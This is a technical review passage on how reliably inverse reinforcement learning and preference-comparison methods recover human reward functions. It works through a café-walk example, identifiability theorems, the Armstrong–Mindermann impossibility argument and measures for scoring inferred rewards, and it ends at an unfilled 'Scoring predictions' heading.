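# How reliably inverse reinforcement learning and related methods recover human preferences

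## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer what an agent wants from what it does. Given an agent's behaviour, they search for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. According to the discussion site LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, partly with people and animals in mind, whose reward functions nobody can observe directly. Closely related methods learn from other evidence, most often a person's choices between two examples of behaviour.

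Recovering a reward has an advantage over copying behaviour because a reward carries over to new circumstances. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert driver's routes. If the robot only copies the driver's turns, it has no guidance at a junction the driver never visited, but if it infers that the driver favours high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan its own route. This helps only if the inferred reward (the one the method returns) is close to the true reward (the one the agent acts on), and a method will return some reward function whether or not it is close.

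### A walk to the café

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices that follow one another, consists of states, actions, transitions, a reward and a discount factor. In a simple example, a walker starts on the first of four squares in a row, with a café on the fourth. The *state* is the walker's position, and the *actions* available at each moment are stepping one square towards the café and waiting. The *transitions* are the rule for what follows each action. Here a step always succeeds, though on an icy street it might fail one time in ten. The *reward* is −1 for every moment spent on the first three squares and 0 in the café, where the walk ends. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 one moment from now counts as −0.9 now.

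A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on. It equals the current reward plus γ times the value of the next state, a relation called the Bellman equation. For a walker who never waits, the third square has value −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, the second −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and the first −2.71.

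Actions have values too. Write Q\*(s, a) for what the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

where s′ is the next state. On the third square, stepping is worth −1 and waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q\* in every state, so it walks straight to the café.

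### From the walk back to the reward

Now suppose that an observer sees the walk and knows the street, but does not know the rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. If the agent takes action a₁ in every state, the condition is that for each alternative action a,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

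Here R is the list of rewards, one for each state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ turns rewards into values. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the short derivation. When the reward depends only on the state, two actions taken in the same state earn the same immediate reward, so the better action is the one that leads to better states.

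Many reward functions pass this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that makes the gap between the observed policy and the alternatives as wide as possible. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), the method also caps the size of the rewards, because the gap could otherwise grow without limit, and adds a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. The result is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.

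This formulation is brittle because it does not include probability. If a walker sometimes steps and sometimes waits on the third square, both actions can be optimal only if they are equally good, which requires the penalty for standing in the street to be zero. A single wait by a walker who otherwise steps therefore forces the inferred penalty to zero.

### A model of imperfect choice

Later methods put a *behavioural model* between the reward and the behaviour, that is, an assumed rule that turns a reward function into actions. The usual one describes a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which takes better actions more often but not always:

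$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

The sum runs over all the available actions, and β is the *rationality parameter*. With two actions, only the difference between their values matters, and on the third square that difference is 0.9. At β = 0 the walker chooses at random and steps 50% of the time. At β = 1 it steps 71% of the time. At β = 10 it steps 99.99% of the time, waiting about once in 8,000 choices. These percentages depend on the scale of the rewards as well as on β, since the formula multiplies the two. A walker with β = 1 and a penalty of 10 per moment therefore behaves exactly like one with β = 10 and a penalty of 1.

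*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the formula predicted human actions well or allowed accurate learning from human demonstrations. But the formula only allows for random noise, in which mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. It cannot represent a *bias*, which is a systematic departure from optimal choice, such as always giving too little weight to the future. An assumed model of behaviour is *misspecified* when it differs from how the agent behaves.

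Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the Boltzmann formula into a statistical method. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, as opposed to exploring, and that its policy does not change over time. Each observed action then counts as separate evidence, and the likelihood of the data D (the probability of the observed actions if R were the reward) is a product, which *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes out in full:

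$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

Multiplying P(D | R) by a prior, P(R), which expresses how plausible each reward function was beforehand, gives the posterior, P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R). Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error, to the most probable reward, because the posterior often has several separate peaks. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of this approach, returning the most probable reward when the observer knows the whole policy, the policy is optimal, and the prior is a Laplace distribution that favours rewards near zero.

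Suppose an observer watching the walker starts out thinking that the café reward above and a reward of zero everywhere are equally plausible, then sees three steps in a row. Under the zero reward, each step has probability one half, so the likelihood is 0.125. Under the café reward with β = 1, the likelihood is about 0.33, which raises the probability of the café reward from 50% to 73%. If the observer assumes β = 10 instead, the likelihood is nearly 1 and the probability rises to 89%. The difference between 73% and 89% comes entirely from the observer's assumption about the walker. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the Boltzmann formula can also be replaced by any other model of the agent, which gives a different likelihood.

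The maximum-entropy method, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, assigns probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions. It describes a route ζ by a list of features, f_ζ, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and takes the reward of the route to be a weighted sum of them, with weights θ. Among all the distributions over routes that reproduce the agent's average feature counts, it picks the one that is otherwise as random as possible. In a world without chance, that distribution has the form

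$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method then finds the weights that maximise the log-likelihood of the observed routes, Σ log P(ζᵢ | θ). In practice it raises or lowers each weight until the routes that the model predicts contain, on average, as much of each feature as the routes that the agent took.

The Bayesian and maximum-entropy likelihoods look alike but can assign different probabilities to the same behavior. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Bayesian model assigns probability action by action, so it splits the probability equally at the first turn, giving 25% to each of the two routes that share a turn and 50% to the third.

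Where chance affects what happens next, a refinement called maximum *causal* entropy replaces the route formula with a policy. It uses a "soft" value, V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)), which allows for the agent's own future noise where Q\* supposes perfect play from the next move on. The method maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_R(a \mid s), \qquad \pi_R(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

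Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) called this the most popular formulation of the problem, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) still describes many current methods as based on maximum entropy, causal or otherwise. The experimenter usually chooses β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a version in which the experimenter fixes a separate β for each demonstrator before the method fits the reward.

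### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations require a person who can do the task. Comparisons only require a person who can tell which of two attempts is better, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, base their research programme on the assumption that for many tasks judging is easier than doing. The person sees two stretches of behaviour, A and B, and picks one. The standard *preference model*, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is the logistic formula

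$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

where A ≻ B means that the person prefers A, and R(A) is the sum of the rewards along A. The method maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and β = 1, so a difference of 1 in reward means that the person picks the better option 73% of the time. Developers of chat assistants fit reward models to human ratings with the same formula. Whether people really compare by summed reward, or by how far each stretch falls short of good decisions, is something that experiments with people have to settle.

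### Two meanings of "rate"

The rate at which these methods recover preferences can mean two things. The *convergence rate* is how fast the error of the inferred reward shrinks as observations accumulate. The *success rate* is the share of runs, each with fresh data, in which the inferred reward passes a stated test. Methods that do better on one often do not do better on the other.

Suppose the walker on the third square has β = 1 and a true cost of 1 per moment, and an observer who wrongly assumes β = 10 estimates the cost from repeated choices. The walker steps 71% of the time and waits the other 29%. A nearly perfect chooser would wait that often only if it hardly minded standing in the street, so the cost that fits is 0.1. With more data, the estimate converges on 0.1 at the usual statistical rate, where four times the observations halve the scatter, so the rate gives the observer no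 sign of a problem. However long the observer watches, the estimate will almost never come within 10% of the true cost.

The same estimates succeed under a more lenient test, which requires only that a policy optimised for the inferred reward walks to the café. Any positive cost is enough, so the observer succeeds whenever the walker has stepped more often than waited. This happens in 71% of runs after one observed choice, in 93% after eleven, and in nearly all of them eventually. Gammelli and colleagues set out a similar general result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A policy whose average feature counts closely match the expert's will perform almost as well as the expert, even if the inferred reward is wrong. Success rates and convergence rates therefore mean little unless the reader knows, respectively, which test was used and what the estimate is converging to.

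### The missing answer key

Calculating either rate requires knowing the true reward, and nobody knows a person's true reward. Asking people does not solve the problem because, as Leike and colleagues note, users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want from a task. Researchers have found three ways around this, each with a drawback.

The most common way to test these methods is to simulate the agent. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and random rewards. They ran two kinds of artificial agent on them, one that had not quite finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Because they knew the true rewards, they could measure how far each inferred reward was from the true one and how much true reward the resulting policy lost. Their method did substantially better than Ng and Russell's on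 both measures. This test is harder than one that draws its data from the Boltzmann formula, because these agents' failings differ from the noise in the formula. But a simulated agent errs only in the ways its programmer thought of, so success with such agents may not extend to people.

Experimenters can also teach people a reward, for instance by paying them according to a points scheme, and then try to recover the scheme from their play. This tests the method on real human behaviour, including mistakes, but not on the participants' own preferences, which are what researchers ultimately want to recover. Participants may also misunderstand the scheme, get bored, or care about something besides the money, in which case the reward they act on differs from the scheme used to check the result.

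The remaining option is to let people pursue their own goals and score only the model's predictions. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, fitted their model to a fifth of the usable trips, and tested it on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77% for the action-by-action model and 72% for a simple rule that picks the fastest route. The improvement is statistically significant, but the fastest-route rule achieved most of the predictive success without learning anything about what drivers want. The fitted model also treats each additional stretch of road, whatever its length, as equivalent to 1.4 extra seconds of driving, and no existing measurement could confirm or refute that figure.

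## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences

Before running a recovery test, an experimenter has to work out what unlimited data could show. If two reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, no amount of observation can distinguish them, and a method that returns the "wrong" one has not made an error. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function that fits the observed behaviour under the assumed behavioural model. The true reward is *identifiable* if this set contains only the true reward and harmless variations on it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that a failure of identifiability is a property of the model rather than of any one estimator, so a better algorithm cannot fix it.

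### Changes that leave behaviour the same

The simplest such change is to rescale the reward, because the Boltzmann formula multiplies the reward by β. If an agent picks option a over option b 73% of the time, β times the difference in reward must equal ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. The difference could be 1 with β = 1, or 0.1 with β = 10.

The relative sizes of the differences can still be recovered. If the agent also picks b over c 88% of the time, β times that difference is about 2, so the gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b, whatever the value of β. A perfectly optimal agent's choices show only the sign of the difference, because it picks a over b every time, whether a is slightly better or vastly better.

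Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is harder to spot. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with Φ = 0 wherever the process ends, and replace the reward R with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the state that follows. The agent in effect pays Φ(s) on leaving a state and receives γΦ(s′) on entering the next. Over a whole path these payments cancel, except for the one at the starting state, which is the same for every path from there. So the agent's ranking of its options does not change.

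On the café street, γ is 0.9 and every moment outside the café earns −1. If Φ is the value of each square (−2.71, −1.9 and −1 on the street, and 0 in the café), a step from the third square into the café earns −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 under the new reward, and the other two steps also earn 0. Waiting earns −0.73 on the first square, −0.81 on the second and −0.9 on the third. The new reward describes someone who has no interest in coffee and does not mind the street, but dislikes standing still. On the third square, stepping is still better than waiting by 0.9, so with β = 1 a walker with either reward steps 71% of the time. The two walkers also behave alike on the other squares.

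Adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change which behaviour is best, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people choose routes and activities, limits this to cases where the agent cannot affect how long the process lasts. The café walker can affect this, so if each moment on the street earned +1 instead of −1, and the café still earned nothing, the walker would stay outside for ever.

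Behaviour also leaves rewards largely undetermined in places the agent never goes. A Boltzmann-rational agent eventually tries every action, so the observer misses only places it cannot reach. An optimal agent may pass a park every day without going in, and the observer cannot tell whether it finds the park dull or frightening. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the park's reward can take any value that does not make going in better than what the agent did instead. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for noisy agents to continuous states and actions. In a fixed environment, the reward changes that leave their behaviour unchanged are exactly potential shaping and changes to rewards for events with probability zero.

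Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write down the whole feasible reward set for an agent that follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. Pick any function v that gives a number to each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy π and has v as its (soft) value function:

$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

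The policy determines the first term, but the data do not restrict v. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. An action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of the states it leads to, and a single policy is not enough to distinguish the two.

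Methods that must return one reward need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to choose one, which gives the estimate a definite target, but that target is not guaranteed to be the true reward.

### Which ambiguities matter for which use

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and colleagues count a data source as good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. The table shows some of their results, which assume unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

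| What the observer sees | What stays ambiguous | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of an optimal agent | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits | Yes, from the same starting points |
| Behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β | Potential shaping, the division of reward among the chance outcomes of an action, and rewards in unreachable places | Yes |
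| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length, with known β | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Comparisons without mistakes | At least the scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order | Not where chance affects the outcome |

In the last two rows, the person who makes mistakes is more informative than the one who never does, because under Boltzmann noise mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows. If someone always ranks a above b above c, their ranking doesn't show whether they would prefer b for certain or a coin toss between a and c. They should take b if the rewards are 3, 2 and 0, but toss the coin if the rewards are 3, 1 and 0. The advantage of noisy choices depends on the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that it disappears under many other kinds of noise, and that real demonstrators are rarely either optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

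An experimenter who only wants a good policy for the environment that produced the data can therefore tolerate most of the ambiguity. Using the reward in a different environment is much riskier. Suppose roadworks close the last stretch of the café street, so that a walker who steps forward from the third square stays where they are, while anyone who waits rides a shuttle bus to the café. Someone who wants coffee should wait for the bus. But if the method had inferred a dislike of standing still and recorded it as a penalty of 0.9 for waiting, a policy optimised for that reward would walk into the barrier for ever, because walking carries no penalty.

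Skalse and colleagues prove that the change in the environment need not be so drastic. If rewards can depend on where a move ends up, behaviour can reveal only an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Suppose steps on an icy street fail 10% of the time. Adding 900 to the reward for a failed step and subtracting 100 from the reward for a successful one leaves the average, and so the behaviour, unchanged. On a street where steps fail 11% of the time, the same alteration raises the average by 10. Because such alterations can be any size, the feasible set includes rewards that are wrong by any amount wherever the new transitions differ from the old. Capping the size of rewards would limit the error. So would requiring that rewards not depend on a move's outcome, but the theorem applies only when they can.

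Some researchers try to recover something less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which deals with several agents that respond to each other, looks for a reward under which the players' best responses are approximately the same as under the exact one. Even such a reward can be impossible to find when the observer has seen only one fixed pair of policies.

### When a second environment or discount rate settles the matter

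Cao and colleagues also prove that a second set of observations can remove nearly all the ambiguity. They consider two agents that share a reward but differ in their discount factors or in the transitions they face. Each policy on its own leaves one free number per state. The requirement that both policies come from the same reward supplies one equation for every combination of state and action, and if the actions have sufficiently varied effects, these equations settle the free numbers. The exact condition is that

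$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') \;=\; \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ has the same value in every state. (The tildes mark the second agent's discount factor and transitions.) When the condition holds, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant.

The café street satisfies this for any two different discount factors, provided that the café counts as a square where the walker stays. The walker who wants coffee and the walker who dislikes standing still behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, waiting on the third square is worth only 0.5 less than stepping for the first walker, because delaying the coffee matters less. For the second, the gap is still 0.9. With β = 1, the first walker steps 62% of the time and the second 71%, so an observer with enough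 data can tell them apart.

The theorem requires that the observer know β, both discount factors and both sets of transitions, that the two agents have the same reward, and that both follow the behavioural model. These conditions are easy to arrange in a simulation. With people, an observer rarely knows that two individuals share a reward, let alone how heavily each discounts the future. Cao and colleagues add that the equations should be well conditioned, because otherwise small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the recovered reward. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much a second environment helps when data are limited.

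Without noise, the observer needs more environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) addresses the ambiguity that remains after scale and constant shifts, which it treats as superficial. If the observer can place the agent in any environment, they can find a reward on d states to within an error of ε using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). The user may not need to recover the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that data from environments with linearly independent transitions can guarantee a reward that transfers, even where the reward remains partly ambiguous.

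One environment can be enough when the observer knows something about the form of the reward. Cao and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the state. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one move from the same state. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The café street meets this condition because from each square the walker can either stay or move to the next one. But the result relies on assuming, before any data arrive, that the walker does not dislike standing still, since such a dislike would depend on the action and not on the square.

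Kim, Shiragur and colleagues found in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a deadline can serve the same purpose as the second discount rate. An agent with one move left weighs only the immediate rewards and whatever it receives at the end, while an agent with more moves left also weighs the future. Comparing the choices made at these two stages lets the observer separate present from future rewards. Cao and colleagues restate the result for noisy agents whose actions have deterministic outcomes, whose reward does not change over time, and whose final payoff the observer knows. If such an agent can stay put in its starting state and can reach every other state within d moves, the observer can identify its reward up to a constant from a horizon of d + 1 moves, or four moves in the café street example.

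The positive result does not hold in other layouts. If an agent must always alternate between two groups of states, adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other leaves its behaviour unchanged. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to environments with randomness, provided the agent has enough sufficiently different actions. The observer must also see many separate trips, because the policy now depends on the time remaining.

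### When the behavioural model is unknown

All these theorems assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer without that knowledge. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p, the behavioural model, can be any function that turns a reward into a policy. They give a proof, which they call trivial, that even an observer who knows the person's whole policy learns nothing about R. Any reward is compatible with that policy, because p could be the function that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

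Suppose that a walker always goes straight to the café. The natural explanation is that the walker dislikes being in the street and chooses well. These explanations fit equally well:

- The walker has a reward of zero everywhere and steps forward regardless.
- The walker earns 1 for doing whatever the observed policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and grabs the largest immediate reward.
- The walker earns −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and grabs the smallest immediate reward.
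- The walker *enjoys* the street exactly as much as the natural explanation has them dislike it, and always chooses as badly as possible.

The last of these works for any agent. Define the reversed model −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original behaviour. The two pairs make the same predictions in every environment, so the previous section's remedy fails. An assistant that adopted the reversed reward would try to keep the walker out of the café. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy an assistant follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make the assistant's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

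Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program can run the simplest pair that fits the behaviour to obtain the policy, then use a few more lines to wrap that policy in any of the first three explanations above. Each of them is therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, and a program that picks the smallest number is no longer than one that picks the largest. Counting running time as well as length does not help.

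To complete their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible explanation of a person to be more complicated than the degenerate ones, but they only conjecture that it is. They point out that a sensible explanation would have to include many details about bias, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and change their minds about it. These points show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible explanation could still be the shortest way to generate it. The conjecture is therefore weaker than the rest of the paper, but the reversed pair does not depend on it and is enough to rule out simplicity as a general solution.

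Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, in a post that the AI Alignment Forum republished in its series on value learning. In what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", a researcher has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even in this form.

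Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person is enough to imitate them, but an assistant meant to do better than the person must also know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. The model of mistakes therefore determines what the assistant will change. Researchers cannot learn this model by the usual method of rewarding accurate prediction, because a prediction can be accurate without distinguishing the mistakes from the rest. Simple models of error have worked in narrow tasks, such as driving from one point to another, which Ziebart and colleagues tested with taxi drivers. Christiano mentions driving too, but doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

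### Replies to the impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their impossibility result by proposing added assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behaviour, or which rewards are plausible. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must already share some, because people often agree about what others want and when others are acting foolishly. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. With a positive β, it excludes both the walker with no preferences, who would choose at random, and the walker who enjoys the street but chooses badly. This is how the identifiability theorems avoid the impossibility result. But if the model is wrong, the method may produce a wrong reward just as firmly, so it is useful to ask how little an observer can assume and still recover something close to the true reward.

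Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning pair. Her call fits both explanations, although her reward in the second is the exact negative of her reward in the first. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, the observer would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. Asking her is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and using it requires assuming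 that she is sincere and understands her own motives.

Experimenters can also begin with tasks whose reward they already know. Behaviour on those tasks shows how the person turns a reward into actions, and the experimenters can then apply the same behavioural model to tasks where the reward is unknown. If someone walks to the café after being promised £10 for getting there, they probably don't habitually choose the worst available action. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that learns the behavioural model this way, or that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the model to fit a systematically irrational agent. They consider the second approach a promising first try. Using known tasks still requires assuming that the person really wanted the £10 and that they make the same kinds of mistake when no one is paying them. Behaviour alone cannot confirm either assumption.

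## Choosing a measure of success

An experimenter who knows the true reward still has to decide how close an inferred reward must be to it, and different measures can rank the same two estimates in opposite orders. Suppose a person's true rewards for three options, a, b and c, are 1.0, 0.9 and 0. Estimate A swaps the first two values (0.9, 1.0, 0), and estimate B swaps the last two (1.0, 0, 0.9).

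Suppose an assistant picks the option with the highest estimated reward. Under estimate A it chooses b, and the person gets a reward of 0.9. Under estimate B it chooses a, and the person gets 1.0. If a sells out, the assistant still chooses b under A, and the person still gets 0.9, but under B it chooses c, and the person gets nothing.

### Comparing the estimate with the true reward

Bayesian methods give each candidate reward a probability, so an experimenter can score them by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the method gives to the true reward:

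$$-\ln P(R \mid D)$$

The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a method gives to the true reward. A probability of 10% scores 2.3, and lower is better. The score penalizes overconfidence, because a method does best on average by reporting the probabilities that its evidence supports. But the score is 2.3 whether the other 90% goes to a near miss or to a very different reward. It is infinite if the true reward lies outside the preference class, the set of rewards that the method considers. The experimenter also has to group rewards that lead to the same choices, such as rescaled copies of the true reward. Otherwise a method that divides its probability equally among the true reward and nine such copies also scores 2.3.

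Where a method returns a single estimate, the simplest measure is the *squared parameter distance*,

$$\sum_i (\hat w_i - w_i)^2$$

where w lists the true rewards of the options, or the true weights on features such as speed and comfort, and ŵ lists the estimated ones. It is 0.02 for A and 1.62 for B. The trouble is that it depends on scale. An estimate of exactly twice the true reward has an error of 1.81, worse than B's, though it never leads to a wrong choice. Multiplying the true reward by −0.01 reverses every preference and gives an error of 1.85, hardly any worse. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make the point in general: two rewards can be far apart and rank all policies identically, or very close together and rank them in opposite orders.

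*Cosine similarity*, which roboticists often call alignment, removes the scale by measuring the angle between the two lists:

$$\frac{\hat w \cdot w}{\lVert \hat w\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for a perfect match, and it is 0.99 for estimate A and 0.55 for estimate B. It changes when a constant is added to an estimate, even though no choice between options does. If both estimates gave every option 10 more points, the similarities would be 0.84 and 0.81. Subtracting each list's average first removes this effect and gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is 0.98 for A and −0.34 for B.

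Neither measure accounts for how the assistant turns the estimate into behaviour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, illustrate this with a robot that drives at constant speed and chooses how tightly to turn. The user gives a short path and a smooth path a weight of 0.5 each. One estimate has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, another 0.6 and 0.4, and both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the user's weights. For one destination, the first estimate leads to a path worth −5.92 to the user and the second to a path worth −6.36, where the best possible is −5.84. For another destination, the second estimate leads to the best possible path, worth −3.39, and the first to a path worth −3.56.

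Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the loss of true reward can be arbitrarily large even when the cosine similarity is as close to 1 as one likes, so long as it is not exactly 1. This depends on letting the features take arbitrarily large values. Let φ\* be the features of the truly best path and φ̂ those of the path that the robot picks. Since the robot picks the best path according to ŵ, ŵ·φ̂ is at least ŵ·φ\*, and it follows that

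$$w\cdot(\phi^* - \hat\phi) \;\le\; (w-\hat w)\cdot(\phi^*-\hat\phi) \;\le\; \lVert w-\hat w\rVert\,\lVert \phi^*-\hat\phi\rVert$$

The left-hand side is the loss. With three separate options, the last factor is √2, so the loss from estimate A is at most 0.2 (the actual loss is 0.1). The limit for B is 1.8, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. Accurate weights on a sensible scale therefore protect the user where the features are bounded, but inaccurate weights may or may not do harm.

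Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested how often cosine similarity misleads by drawing random weights for three simulated robots: a vehicle moving among people, a car on a road and an arm serving drinks. Over 1,000 combinations of user and task, the correlation between an estimate's cosine similarity and the reward it earned averaged between 0.41 and 0.45, but ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some tasks, estimates with a similarity of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the available reward. The weights were random rather than learned, so a real method's estimates may behave differently.

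### Scoring the resulting behaviour

Experimenters can instead optimise a policy π̂ for the inferred reward and see how much true reward it collects. If J(π) is the expected total of true reward under policy π, the *normalised return* is

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

where π\* is an optimal policy. Choosing at random among the three options earns 0.63 on average, so A scores 0.73 and B scores a perfect 1. Once a sells out, random choice earns 0.45. A then scores 1, and B scores −1, which is much worse than choosing at random.

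Some robotics papers use the *relative reward*, which leaves out the random baseline and divides J(π̂) by J(π\*). A scores 0.9 on this measure. The ratio depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, so if every option were truly worth 10 points more, A would score 0.99 for the same mistake. The choice of measure can change a reported success rate. Experimenters have used 0.9 as the cut-off for near-optimal behaviour in tests with people, and at that cut-off A passes on relative reward but fails on normalised return.

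A high return in one environment is weak evidence of a high return in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a case much like estimate B, in which an agent that has learned the wrong order for its second and third choices still goes to the right place until its first choice becomes unreachable. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that a relative reward close to 1 in the training environment does not guarantee one above 0 in a test environment. In their simulations, the average correlation between relative reward in training and in testing was 0.44 for the vehicle, 0.48 for the car and 0.80 for the serving arm. To claim that a reward transfers, an experimenter has to measure the return in several changed environments, including some that remove the agent's favourite options.

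A low return also doesn't show whether the inferred reward was wrong or the learning algorithm failed to optimise a correct one. A high return can be misleading too. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a policy and a reward function together, and the policy can score well even when the reward function is not good enough to train a new policy. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of the method in a maze where a policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. The policies from the adversarial training scored −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the same inferred rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

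### Scoring predictions

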